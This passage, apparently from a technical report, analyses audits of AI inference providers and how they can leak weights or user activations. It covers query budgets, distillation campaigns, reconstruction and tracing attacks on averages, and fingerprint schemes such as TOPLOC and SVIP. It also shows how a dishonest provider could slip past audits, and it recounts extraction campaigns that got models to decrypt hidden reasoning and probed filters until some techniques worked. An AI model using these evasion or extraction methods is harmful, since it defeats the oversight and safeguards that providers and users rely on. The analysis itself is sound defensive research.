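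Lim and Yong tested this attack on GPT-2, with two false chunks among 25 and ten of the 25 sampled. An audit should have caught the fraud 65% of the time, but the attacker found a commitment that escaped detection after three attempts on average, and never needed more than 16 in 200 trials. Each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop. In the Llama-2-70B setting, a single false chunk escapes detection 98% of the time, so the first attempt would nearly always work.

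One solution is to take so many samples that retrying is very unlikely to succeed. Song's system uses 315 samples when the provider's own hash chooses them, which keeps the chance of success below $2^{-40}$ even after $2^{64}$ attempts. With a random seed from outside, it uses 153, partly because that version has a looser target, a chance of $2^{-20}$ over at most $2^{30}$ attempts. In both versions, a provider can by default skip just under half of the computation in each category without any risk of failing. Lowering that limit to 10% raises the first figure from 315 samples to 2,073. Song's system can use this many because the samples stay hidden. In a protocol that disclosed them, each extra sample would add to the leak.

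The other solution is to take the random number from someone else. Lim and Yong suggest a fresh number from the auditor, or one from a public source that releases random values on a schedule. The provider must register exactly one commitment for each request before the number appears. Otherwise it could register hundreds and later pick the most favorable one, or choose among the public source's past values.

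If the auditor alone supplies the number, it can steer the path towards rows it hasn't seen, which reduces the number of queries needed to copy a full 4,096-row layer from about 36,000 to 4,096. Hashing the auditor's number together with the provider's commitment doesn't prevent this, because an auditor that sees the commitment first can try different numbers until the hash points to the row it wants. For one layer that takes about 4,096 tries, which is trivial to compute. The auditor should therefore commit to its number before the provider commits to the trace, or both sides should use a public value that neither controls.

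The provider can still refuse to open a sample that would expose it. If refusing carries no penalty, a dishonest provider will do this every time, and the audit will catch nothing. Treating every refusal as fraud would be too harsh, because Sable's integer arithmetic is undefined for some inputs and an honest provider has to abort on them. Lim and Yong leave the penalty to whoever runs the service, but they recommend recording missed deadlines and tying any retry to the original request, so that a provider can't get a new sample by refusing.

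### Reusing the same positions

A provider worried about leaking its weights might ask the auditor to check the same positions every time. If the auditor always opens the same 299 rows of a 4,096-row layer, repeated audits never expose more than 7.3% of the layer.

In the random-path protocol, reusing the same rows of weights would not stop the leak, because each new query would still open new activation vectors, which the auditor could use to solve for the remaining rows. Reuse is an effective limit only if the openings are small, like the feature scores in Liu's protocol.

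Reusing the same positions makes cheating much harder to detect. Once the provider has answered for all of them, it can correct only the neurons that the auditor will look at. With 299 fixed rows per layer, it would have to compute only 7.3% of each layer honestly and could invent the rest. If the auditor also repeated the same question, nothing new would leak, but the provider could store its first answer and send it again.

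*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) scores each layer by how strongly changes to it are likely to affect the output, then audits the highest-scoring ones that fit the auditor's budget. In the paper's tests with random noise, this covered more of the attacked layers than other ways of choosing. But a fixed choice means each layer is audited either always or never, and a provider that knows the rule can cheat in the layers that are never audited.

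Their answer is to mix the two approaches. After the provider has committed, the auditor uses its preferred layers with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise makes a random choice within its budget. If the random choice covers each layer with probability at least $c$, then every layer has an audit probability of at least

$$(1-\gamma)\,c$$

even if the provider knows the whole policy. With $\gamma = 80\%$ and $c = 25\%$, this is 5%, and 59 audits would give a 95% chance of inspecting any particular layer at least once. Inspecting a layer may still not be enough to find the fault. If 1% of the values in it are wrong and the auditor opens 100 of them, it has a 63% chance of hitting a wrong one, so the auditor would need more than 90 audits.

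If the audits disclose weights, the mixture also makes those of the preferred layers leak much faster than the rest, and Baser and colleagues expect these layers to influence the output most. A provider could lower $\gamma$ to spread the exposure more evenly, but the auditor would then use more of its budget on layers where tampering matters less.

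## What can rate limits and query budgets prevent?

When each answer leaks a little, a rate limit only slows the leak, while a lifetime query budget caps the total. In Sable, a recipient could solve for a closed model's weights after about 19,000 proofs. At one proof a minute per account, a single account would collect that many in about 13 days, and a hundred accounts that pooled their answers would need about three hours.

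If the provider instead issued no more than 1,900 proofs across all recipients, those proofs would expose about 7% of the encoded weights, however many accounts asked and however long they waited. Solberg's attack needs half of the encoded weights. The budget is also half of the roughly 3,800 proofs that would, in principle, contain enough information to single out the weights. All recipients have to share this budget, because ten auditors with 1,900 proofs each could pool them and reach 19,000.

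The number of answers a provider gives is

$$N = r \times a \times t$$

where $r$ is the rate per account, $a$ the number of accounts and $t$ the time the interface stays open. An ordinary rate limit fixes only $r$. It becomes a budget if the provider fixes the other two as well. For example, five proofs a day, shared among all recipients of a model that stays in service for a year, add up to 1,825. Even then, retiring the model may not end the matter, because a successor trained from the same weights will resemble it.

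Some systems have a budget built in. The commitment in FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs, according to Solberg.

### What to count

The number of queries is often a poor unit for a budget. With a limit of 100 queries, the recipient gets about 100 pairs of activation vectors for each layer if each query opens one random path, as in the protocol of Anchuri and colleagues. If each query returns the full trace of a 4,096-token prompt, the recipient gets 409,600 pairs for each layer, 100 times as many as it takes to solve for a matrix with 4,096 inputs. In Solberg's system, the trace of one 16,384-token sequence has about 600 billion values, nearly 20 times the number of weights in the model.

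Counting tokens would fix this for full traces, but it would overcharge an auditor who opens one row of a long trace. Counting disclosed numbers treats both kinds of query more fairly, though it ignores the fact that some numbers add nothing new. The best unit depends on the secret:

| What the provider wants to protect | What to count |
|---|---|
| A weight matrix, if answers include a layer's inputs and outputs | Pairs of activation vectors for that layer |
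| Weights that the provider has encoded and committed to, as in Sable | Different encoded values opened |
| The final matrix, if answers include output scores | Vectors of scores |
| Users' text | Conversations from which the auditor receives activations |

Sable's encoded weights never change, so opening the same value twice reveals nothing new, and the provider needs to count that value only once. Activations change with every prompt, so the provider has to count every opening.

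A provider that offers several kinds of query also has to count them against the same budget if they leak the same secret. Suppose it allows 2,000 activation vectors per layer through explanation queries and another 2,100 through proof queries. Neither limit alone gives an attacker enough vectors to solve for a matrix with 4,096 inputs, but the combined 4,100 are just enough.

### How attackers spread queries over many accounts

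In 2026 several companies published figures on large campaigns to copy their models. These campaigns collected text, not activations. Many sought reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Providers usually hide or summarise these traces. The figures are still useful here because they show how many accounts a determined attacker can obtain.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes the largest campaign, attributing more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba. They used a fixed prompt to make Claude write out its reasoning before each answer. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators moved their traffic to a second pool. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* cites an earlier count of 28.8 million exchanges through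 more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added together.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a smaller campaign against the company's own models, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI then found related activity by more than 15,000 users and had stopped it by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

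The last column of the table divides the companies' figures to show how little each account had to do.

| Operator named by the company | Model attacked | Period | Requests | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Claude | Busiest day | nearly 3 million | more than 3,500 | about 860 |
| Zhipu | Claude | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | Claude | 20 days | more than 400,000 | more than 1,500 | about 13 |
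| Moonshot | Claude | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |
| Partly people linked to Moonshot | OpenAI's models | 2 days | 16,000 | more than 4,000 | about 2 |

A cap of 100 requests per account per day would have forced Alibaba and Zhipu to find more accounts. It would hardly have affected the others, whose accounts were on average less active than those of many ordinary customers. An attacker with 5,380 accounts would need less than four minutes to collect 19,000 Sable proofs if each account were limited to one proof per minute, and four days if the limit were one per day.

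The companies' attributions are less certain than their counts. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot, and OpenAI was unsure whether a single actor was behind all the activity. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. The counts also don't measure how many requests succeeded, and the same article notes that OpenAI gave no success rate. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes more than 100,000 prompts that sought the reasoning traces of Google's Gemini, and reports that Google recognised the attack in real time and protected the traces.

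If a query budget covers only one route to a secret, attackers can use another. Some have already avoided other restrictions this way. OpenAI gives customers the model's hidden reasoning as an encrypted block, which they send back with their next request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. The operators copied a block from one conversation and asked a model in another to decrypt it and write it out, so they didn't have to break the encryption themselves. Tom's Hardware reports that independent researchers did something similar with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, giving a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text.

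The provider of an auditing interface can make extra accounts much harder to get by admitting only organisations it has checked. Rate limits then become more useful, since $a$ is small and known. But the proxy services in Anthropic's report also used stolen credentials belonging to legitimate companies, so vetting the account holder doesn't guarantee that they are the one sending the queries.

### Pricing and detecting suspicious queries

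A provider could also make large numbers of queries expensive, but a flat price per query does little to prevent theft. Suppose an auditor needs 299 proofs to check for cheating that affects 1% of replies, and a thief needs 19,000 to recover the weights. The thief pays only about 64 times as much as the auditor, which a competitor can probably afford.

A price that rises with use better separates the auditor from the thief. If an account's first proof costs one cent, its second two cents and so on, the auditor pays about $450 in total and the thief pays $1.8 million. But a thief with 100 accounts needs only 190 proofs from each and pays about $18,000. Rising prices, like rate limits, therefore depend on the provider's ability to tell which accounts belong to the same user.

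*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic et al., 2022) proposes making a user's computer solve a puzzle before the user can read a prediction. The computer has to find a string that, when added to a given text and hashed, produces a digest starting with a set number of zero bits. Each additional zero bit doubles the expected number of attempts, so 20 zero bits take about a million attempts and 30 take about a billion. The provider estimates how much information the user's queries have extracted, and makes the puzzle harder the more that estimate exceeds what it would expect from a legitimate user.

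This design doesn't work well for activations. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) considered it for models that return representations, which are activation vectors that customers use for their own tasks. The provider can estimate leakage from the probabilities a classifier returns, but representations don't include probabilities. The provider could measure the entropy of the input image instead, but this is unrelated to what the model reveals. Legitimate users are also hard to define, because customers may use representations for almost anything.

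B4B, a defence from 2023, penalises users more as their queries cover more of the representation space. This fits activations better, because a thief who wants to copy the whole model needs broad coverage, but so does an auditor looking for rare faults. If the provider penalised users by making its answers less accurate, an honest proof query would also fail, because the disclosed values would no longer match the commitment.

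The same problem affects the advice in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. On an auditing interface, this would let a dishonest provider excuse any mismatch by claiming that it had mistaken the auditor for a distiller.

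Providers now rely mainly on detection. In February Anthropic said that variations of one prompt could arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Each request looks harmless, but the repetition and narrow subject stand out. By September Anthropic was tracing groups of accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of banning accounts one at a time. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, because attackers spread their requests among these companies and automatically switch routes when one blocks them.

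These methods probably work less well against someone who collects activations to solve for the model's weights, because that attack works with ordinary text. The provider would have to rely on query volume and signs that accounts are linked.

Attackers can also improve their methods by seeing which requests the provider rejects. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority. The laboratory then launched a larger attack using the few techniques that had worked.

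### What a refusal can reveal

In that case, the refusals helped the laboratory learn about the filter. A refusal can also disclose the secret it is meant to protect. Suppose a provider refuses to return activations for any text in its private training data. An outsider can then submit a text and use the provider's response as a perfect test of whether the text is in that data.

Database researchers studied this problem long before language models. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives an example from Kobbi Nissim. A database holds three secret numbers and must not let anyone work out any of them. A user asks for their sum, learns that it is 15, and then asks for the largest, which the database refuses to give. If the largest were more than 5, the user could not work out any of the numbers from the answer, because they would not know which number was the largest or how the rest of the sum was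 split between the other two. The answer would reveal the numbers only if all three were 5, so the user can infer from the refusal that they are.

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed a solution. Here "auditing" means deciding which queries are safe to answer, a job that falls to the provider on an auditing interface. The decision about a new query $q_{i+1}$ may depend only on

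$$q_1,\dots,q_i,\quad a_1,\dots,a_i,\quad q_{i+1}$$

which are the earlier queries, their answers and the new query itself. The user already knows all of these and could predict the decision, so a refusal adds no information. In the example, the database would refuse to give the largest number after any sum of 15, because some set of numbers with that sum would be exposed. It therefore has to refuse many queries that would have been safe. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) later proposed a mechanism for databases that answer a mixture of sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics.

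The same rule applies to a budget for activations. Say a provider has decided that the input vectors it discloses for a layer may span at most 2,048 directions, and those it has already disclosed span 2,000. It is safer for the provider to assume that every token adds a new direction, answering prompts of up to 48 tokens and refusing longer ones, than to run each prompt and count the new directions before deciding. A refusal based on the true count would reveal something about activations that the recipient never received. After answering, the provider can replace the assumed count with the true one, because the recipient now has the vectors and can count the directions itself.

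These refusal rules also help honest auditors. An auditor that can predict when the provider should refuse can treat any other refusal as a breach. This makes it harder for a dishonest provider to use the budget as an excuse to hide a false part of the trace.

A budget shared by several recipients creates another leak. A recipient who is refused sooner than expected learns how many queries the others have been making. Song's design rules out any service-wide request counter that clients could see. A provider can avoid the problem by giving each recipient a fixed share in advance.

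Proof systems can also refuse without anyone deciding to. Many prove an integer version of the model, while the provider's servers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Sometimes the two disagree and an honest provider can't produce a proof. Whether this happens depends on the hidden activations. Song shows that even a very low failure rate matters if there are enough queries. Suppose an outsider has two guesses about a hidden prompt, and knows that a certain request would fail once in $2^{20}$ attempts (about a million) under one guess and never under the other. After $2^{20}$ requests, the chance of at least one failure under the first guess is

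$$1 - \left(1 - 2^{-20}\right)^{2^{20}} \approx 63\%$$

and a single failure settles the question. With a budget of 1,900 requests, the chance would be about 0.2%. A query budget can therefore limit this leak as well, unless the outsider finds requests that fail more often.

Song tries to remove such failures altogether by allowing enough rounding error for every honest computation to pass. This requires the provider's software to stay within published error bounds. In tests on two small models, none of 392,928 blocks of honest computation exceeded the bounds. But with a default setting of PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, 75% of the tested rows in two kinds of matrix multiplication in one model exceeded them, by up to 31 times. Settings that met the requirements slowed a test server by 1% to 3%.

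A provider can't hide this kind of failure by calling it an outage, because the timing of the outage would depend on the hidden activations. Song would allow refusals only for reasons that anyone can check, such as an unsupported feature in the request. The provider would release proofs at fixed times, even if they were ready earlier, because a delay could also leak information.

### What limits cost an honest auditor

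A rate limit is only a small burden on an auditor who is just checking for a substituted model. At one proof a minute, 299 random checks take about five hours.

A lifetime budget is more restrictive. With 1,900 proofs, the auditor could repeat those checks for six months, leaving only about 100 proofs. The provider issued the proofs, so it knows how many remain and could wait until they run out before cheating. The budget therefore has to last as long as the model is in service. An auditor could spread out the checks and run them at random times, but at five a day it would take two months to reach 299. A provider that began cheating on 1% of replies would probably be caught, but perhaps only after weeks.

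Splitting the budget among auditors makes each one less likely to detect cheating. One auditor with all 1,900 proofs would have a 95% chance of detecting a provider that cheats on 0.16% of its replies. If ten auditors had 190 proofs each, the provider would have to cheat on about 1.6% of its replies for each auditor to have the same chance. They could recover the difference by pooling their results, but they would have to trust one another. Without fixed shares, a competitor or a friend of the provider could use up the budget to keep others from checking the model.

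Query budgets hurt research most. Training a sparse autoencoder typically requires activations from millions of tokens or more. If the interface returns both the inputs and the outputs of a layer, a budget small enough to protect that layer's weights is too small for this training.

Identity checks also burden honest researchers. In February Anthropic tightened verification for security research programmes, educational accounts and startups, because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Verification also helps a dishonest provider recognise auditors. A budget can still work with the disguised queries in *IMMACULATE* if the provider counts the auditor's requests for an opening and not the original queries.

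## Do averages and compressed fingerprints hide individual activations?

If each answer disclosed less, a provider could answer more queries before revealing too much. It could release an average of many activation vectors instead of the raw vectors, or compress each vector into a short fingerprint. The mean of 1,000 vectors is the same size as one vector, so it can't contain all the information in the original thousand. But a recipient can sometimes recover the original vectors exactly by combining several averages.

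### Subtracting one average from another

The simplest attack, differencing, needs only two averages. Suppose a provider releases the mean $m_n$ of $n$ activation vectors, and also the mean $m_{n-1}$ of the same vectors without the last one. Multiplying each mean by the size of its group turns it back into a sum, and the difference between the two sums is the missing vector:

$$a_n = n\,m_n - (n-1)\,m_{n-1}$$

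If three vectors have a mean of (4, 4) and the first two have a mean of (3, 2), the third is 3 × (4, 4) − 2 × (3, 2) = (6, 8). Averages can leak individual vectors this way without anyone planning an attack. For example, a provider that published a running average of all conversations' vectors, and updated it after each conversation, would reveal every new vector.

Rounding interferes a little, because the multiplication also enlarges the rounding errors. With groups of about 100, the error could be nearly as large as the mean if the means are stored in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, but it would be about 0.001% of the mean if they are stored in 32 bits.

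Refusing to average fewer than 100 vectors doesn't stop differencing, because groups of 101 and 100 are both large enough. Database designers once relied on the same rule, and *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows how to get around it. In its example, a database of 12 university employees refuses any query that matches fewer than two people or more than ten. It needs the upper limit because a total for everyone but one person also reveals that person's data. A questioner knows that Dodd is the only female professor of computer science and wants to know her salary. The women's salaries add up to \$90,000, and those of all the women except computer science professors add up to \$75,000, so Dodd earns \$15,000.

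The questioner doesn't even need a new pair of groups for each target. Let $C$ be the forbidden group, $T$ any other group of moderate size, and $q$ the sum over a group. Then

$$q(C) = q(C \text{ or } T) + q(C \text{ or not } T) - q(\text{everyone})$$

Together, the first two sums on the right include everyone once and the members of $C$ a second time, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves the sum for $C$. If $T$ is the men, the three sums are \$119,000, \$90,000 and \$194,000, so the formula again gives \$15,000. The questioner can get the total for everyone by adding the sums for men and women.

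Denning and colleagues call $T$ a general tracker. If the smallest permitted group has $k$ records out of $N$, any group with between $2k$ and $N-2k$ records can serve as a tracker. With 100,000 conversations and a minimum of 100, any filter matching between 200 and 99,800 conversations qualifies. Denning and colleagues concluded that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics without making its records secure.

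An auditing interface has the same weakness if auditors can choose which conversations to average, for example by language, date or topic. The provider can remove it by assigning each conversation to exactly one group in advance and releasing each group's mean once. The groups then have no members in common, so subtracting one mean from another doesn't isolate a conversation. An attacker might still fill a group with 100 copies of one message, which makes the mean equal to that message's vector. If 99 copies later share a group with a stranger's message, the attacker can subtract their contribution and get the stranger's vector. Assigning conversations to groups at random from all traffic makes this much harder.

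### Reconstruction from overlapping averages

A provider that allowed overlapping groups could check that no group is another group plus one member, but the groups' sums could still reveal individual values. Suppose that of three secret numbers, the first and second add up to 5, the second and third to 7, and the first and third to 6. These pairs pass the check because none contains another. The three sums add up to 18, which counts every number twice, so the total is 9. Subtracting each pair's sum from 9 gives the remaining number, so the three numbers are 2, 3 and 4.

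A recipient who has 1,000 averages over random subsets of 1,000 activation vectors, and knows which vectors are in each subset, can almost certainly solve for every vector. The number of coordinates in each vector doesn't matter, because each average gives one equation for every coordinate.

*Revealing information while preserving privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) showed that reconstruction can work even when the answers are slightly wrong. For example, a database might hold one secret bit for each of 10,000 people, such as whether they have a disease. The attacker repeatedly asks how many people in a random subset have the disease, and every answer is within 2 of the truth. The attacker then looks for a list of 10,000 bits that fits all the answers to within 2.

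A list that is wrong about 400 people usually fails quickly. A random subset contains about half of those people, and the list's count for the subset typically differs from the true count by about 10. Any difference greater than 4 rules the list out, so most queries eliminate it. There are $2^{10{,}000}$ possible lists, but each query eliminates most of the remaining bad ones. After 10,000 random queries, any list that still fits is almost certainly right about more than 96% of the people. Trying every list would be impossible, but linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find a good one if the attacker makes somewhat more queries.

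The typical difference grows with the square root of the number of people the list gets wrong, so the errors in the answers must grow at the same rate to stop the attack. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* gives the textbook name for this result, the "Fundamental Law of Information Recovery", and reports that the attack led directly to the definition of differential privacy.

The other option is to answer far fewer queries than there are records. Dwork and Nissim argued in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that this becomes realistic as databases grow. If a provider with a million conversations released 1,000 averages over random subsets, nobody would have nearly enough equations to solve for all the vectors. The provider would still have to prevent differencing, which can expose one conversation with only two well-chosen averages.

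### Tracing a known vector

Even one average, released once, can reveal whether a particular vector went into it. This attack is called tracing. The attacker has the target's vector $y$, the published mean $m$ of $n$ vectors, and a good estimate of the mean $\mu$ for the population they came from. Each member of the group pulls the published mean slightly towards itself, and the attacker measures this pull with the score

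$$T = (y-\mu)\cdot(m-\mu)$$

Suppose the vectors have $d$ independent coordinates, each with variance $s^2$. If the target isn't in the group, the score is zero on average, with a standard deviation of about $s^2\sqrt{d/n}$. If it is, its own contribution to the mean raises the score by about $s^2 d/n$. Dividing the increase by the standard deviation gives the strength of the signal:

$$\frac{s^2 d/n}{s^2\sqrt{d/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

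For a vector of 4,096 numbers and a group of 100, this is 6.4 standard deviations, which leaves almost no doubt. The last column below assumes the scores follow a bell curve.

| Vectors in the average | Signal, in standard deviations | Members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | more than 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 0.7% |

Real activations are correlated, which weakens the signal. If two coordinates always rise and fall together, the second adds no evidence. For this score, the number that matters is

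$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the vectors' uncorrelated directions. If activations varied equally in 100 directions and hardly at all in the rest, the signal for a group of 100 would be 1 instead of 6.4. A provider shouldn't rely on this, however. An attacker who has collected enough vectors to measure the correlations can rescale all the directions to the same variance, which restores much of the signal unless rounding has drowned out the weaker directions.

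Tracing began in genetics. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, mixed the DNA of up to about 230 people and measured how common each genetic variant was in the mixture. At each of around 500,000 positions in the genome, they checked whether a person's DNA was closer to the mixture or to a reference population, then added up the results. They could detect people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA. In response, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust restricted access to pooled frequencies, which geneticists had assumed hid individuals.

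Dwork, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*, proved that tracing also works when the published averages are distorted and when the attacker has only one reference sample. Their proof covers yes-or-no data and continuous data with independent, normally distributed coordinates. But with only one reference sample, the number of coordinates has to grow with the square of the group size. The figure of 6.4 therefore assumes that the attacker knows the population mean well. An attacker who can compute or request activations for public text can estimate that mean if the text resembles the conversations in the average.

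The attacker also needs the target's vector, which usually requires having its exact text. Tracing can therefore confirm a guess but can't reveal an unknown message. For example, a company could check whether a leaked document was among the audited conversations. If the provider averages activations over training records, tracing becomes a form of membership inference.

### Averages, weights and audits

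Averages do surprisingly little to protect the weights. If a layer computes $y = Wx$ for each vector, the same equation holds for the means:

$$\bar y = W\bar x$$

A pair of averages therefore supplies as many equations as a pair of individual vectors. The averages of different random groups are much more alike than individual vectors are, so rounding the averages would make the recovered weights less accurate. In exact arithmetic, averaging gives no protection unless the provider withholds the averages on one side of the multiplication.

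Averaging also weakens the audit. One false reply among 100 changes the mean by only a hundredth as much as it changes its own activations, and ordinary rounding differences between machines could hide a change that small. The provider might also invent the average. With a Merkle tree, the auditor can check the average only by having the provider reveal every vector in the group, which would undo the protection that averaging gives. Researchers who receive only averages over many conversations also can't train a sparse autoencoder to explain individual activations.

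### TOPLOC's polynomial

Fingerprints avoid some of these problems because they summarise activations from a single reply. Once every 32 tokens, TOPLOC takes the 128 last-layer activations with the greatest magnitude. Ong and colleagues chose large values because rounding affects them least. In 2,000 test queries to Llama 3.1-8B, the exponent, which gives a stored number's rough size, matched between two runs for 99.5% of the 128 largest values, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

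Storing the 128 values with their positions would take six bytes each, or 768 bytes in all. Ong and colleagues instead find a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, and the provider sends its coefficients. If there were only two points, with a value of 5 at position 1 and a value of 9 at position 3, the line $3 + 2x$ would pass through both, so the provider could send just 3 and 2. The real polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. It uses whole-number arithmetic that keeps only remainders after division by a chosen number. The provider sends that number too, which takes the remaining two of the 258 bytes.

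The verifier runs the model on the same text, finds its own 128 largest activations and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. It rejects the reply if more than 38 exponents differ or if the finer digits are too far off on average. Honest runs on different graphics cards and software never produced more than 28 mismatched exponents. A hidden instruction to praise tacos in every reply caused at least 67, and a different model caused at least 125. Smaller changes are harder to catch. Ong and colleagues report only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference, and they expect slight further training to be hard to detect.

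A recipient who knows the 128 positions can recover the exact values by evaluating the polynomial at them. Without the positions, the recipient can still evaluate the polynomial at every possible position, which gives the 128 real values mixed in with many meaningless ones. The real values are all large and of similar size, which would help an attacker narrow down the candidates.

### How much a random projection leaves out

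Activation-DiFR, the fingerprint of Karvonen and colleagues, multiplies the activation vector $a$ by a random matrix $P$ with far fewer rows than columns:

$$f = Pa$$

The provider and the verifier generate the same matrix from a shared seed, and the verifier compares $f$ with the fingerprint of its own activations. The comparison works because random projections approximately preserve distances between vectors (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). Karvonen and colleagues tested fingerprints of up to 64 numbers per token at one byte each, and saved space by fingerprinting only some tokens.

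The table shows the smallest fingerprints that almost perfectly detected a subtle change, storing attention's intermediate results in 8 bits instead of 16. (Almost perfectly means an AUC of at least 0.999, counting only false positive rates below 1%.)

| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR, bytes per token | TOPLOC, bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same type of graphics card | 0.31 | 0.63 |
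| Qwen3-30B, same type | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B, different types | 7.25 | 32 |

A fingerprint that projects a 4,096-number vector down to 64 numbers leaves most of the vector undetermined. The recipient has 64 equations for 4,096 unknowns, so the vector could change in 4,032 independent directions without affecting the fingerprint. On average, the fingerprint captures 1/64 of the vector's squared length.

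Because activations aren't arbitrary vectors, even a short fingerprint may be enough to identify the text. Identifying one token takes only about 17 bits, and a 64-byte fingerprint holds 512 bits. A fingerprint that can detect a change in numerical precision should also easily distinguish most tokens. Someone with the weights could therefore run the token-by-token search on fingerprints instead of full activations.

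### Fixed and fresh projections

If the provider fingerprints the same vector again with a new seed, the recipient gets 64 more equations. A small example is the vector (3, 4). Adding its entries gives 7, which is also true of (2, 5) and many other vectors. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives −1, and only (3, 4) fits both results. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, 64 independent projections of 64 numbers each provide 4,096 equations. If the recipient knows the seeds, it can recover the vector:

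$$a = \begin{pmatrix} P_1 \\ \vdots \\ P_{64} \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} f_1 \\ \vdots \\ f_{64} \end{pmatrix}$$

In practice, 64 projections would be barely enough, because solving a random system with no spare equations greatly magnifies rounding errors. With 128 projections, the typical error in a recovered activation would be about as large as the rounding error in one fingerprint number. An auditor could collect these projections by sending the same prompt 128 times.

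A fixed projection prevents this accumulation, since repeating a prompt returns the same 64 numbers apart from small rounding differences. It also limits what the recipient can learn about the weights. For a matrix $W$ with known inputs $x$, the fingerprints of its outputs are

$$f = (PW)x$$

and with a fixed $P$, no number of queries can reveal more than $PW$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, $PW$ has 64 rows, or 1/64 as many numbers. With fresh projections, every token supplies 64 new equations about $W$ itself, and about 262,000 tokens would provide enough equations to solve for all of it.

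A dishonest provider can adapt to a fixed projection. It could change the activations in the other 4,032 directions without affecting the fingerprint, or train a model that takes less compute to reproduce only the 64 numbers. A random projection prevents this if the auditor reveals it only after the provider has committed to its activations. As with sampled positions, making a new random choice each time makes cheating harder but discloses more about the activations.

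One compromise is to compute the seed from the text, using a secret key that the provider can't see until it has committed. Repeating a prompt would then reveal nothing new. The seed for each token must depend only on the text up to that token. Later text doesn't change the activations there, so if the seed depended on the whole prompt, an attacker could add different endings and collect new projections of the same vector. This protects individual vectors but not the weights, since different texts still produce different projections.

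TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR assume a verifier who already holds the model, so their tests show how well fingerprints detect changes but don't establish that fingerprints keep anything secret from someone without it. Karvonen and colleagues state that their methods can't verify a provider whose weights are closed. In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) object that TOPLOC needs a trusted party to rerun the model. Their method has several verifiers rerun the model and submit sampled activations to a blockchain, where anyone can collect them if the blockchain is public.

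### SVIP's secret test

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) designed SVIP, the scheme whose timing weakness Liu described, to let people who rent computing power from strangers check a reply without running the language model. A small network on the provider's machine compresses the model's last-layer activations for the prompt into 1,024 numbers, or about 4 kilobytes. The user passes these numbers through another small network, which should produce a particular 128-number label if the provider ran the right model.

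In a simpler version of the check without a secret, the provider could compute the correct label itself and search for 1,024 numbers that produced it. This fooled the check 99.9% of the time without running a language model. In the full version, the label depends on both the prompt and a secret that a trusted platform gives only to the user. The provider gets an encoded form of the secret, which changes the 1,024 numbers but doesn't directly reveal the label.

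Across five models with 13 to 70 billion weights, the test wrongly rejected 3% to 4.4% of answers from the right model and accepted less than 3% of answers from smaller substitutes. Users can combine the results of about 30 prompts for a more reliable verdict. The test was less accurate on kinds of prompts missing from its training data, rejecting up to 16% of answers from the right model. It also covers only the prompt, so a provider could run the right model on the prompt and then write the reply with a cheaper one.

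The secret has to change regularly because a cheating provider that collects enough honest examples under one secret can train an adapter that makes a small model's activations pass the test. Sun and colleagues suggest changing the secret every 400 to 600 prompts and retraining the whole system after 200,000 secrets. But each new secret produces a different summary of the same activations, so a user who repeats a prompt under different secrets can learn more about them, as with fresh projections. The compression is nonlinear, so the user can't simply solve linear equations to recover the activations. Sun and colleagues tested whether providers could cheat, but not whether users could recover activations.

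SVIP would also be hard to adapt to a closed model, even though the user never needs the weights. The platform trains SVIP's networks on the model's activations for 150,000 prompts, so a closed provider would have to give the platform those activations. If the provider trained the networks itself, it would know how they turn secrets into labels and might be able to fake the result.

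## What does adding noise guarantee over many queries?

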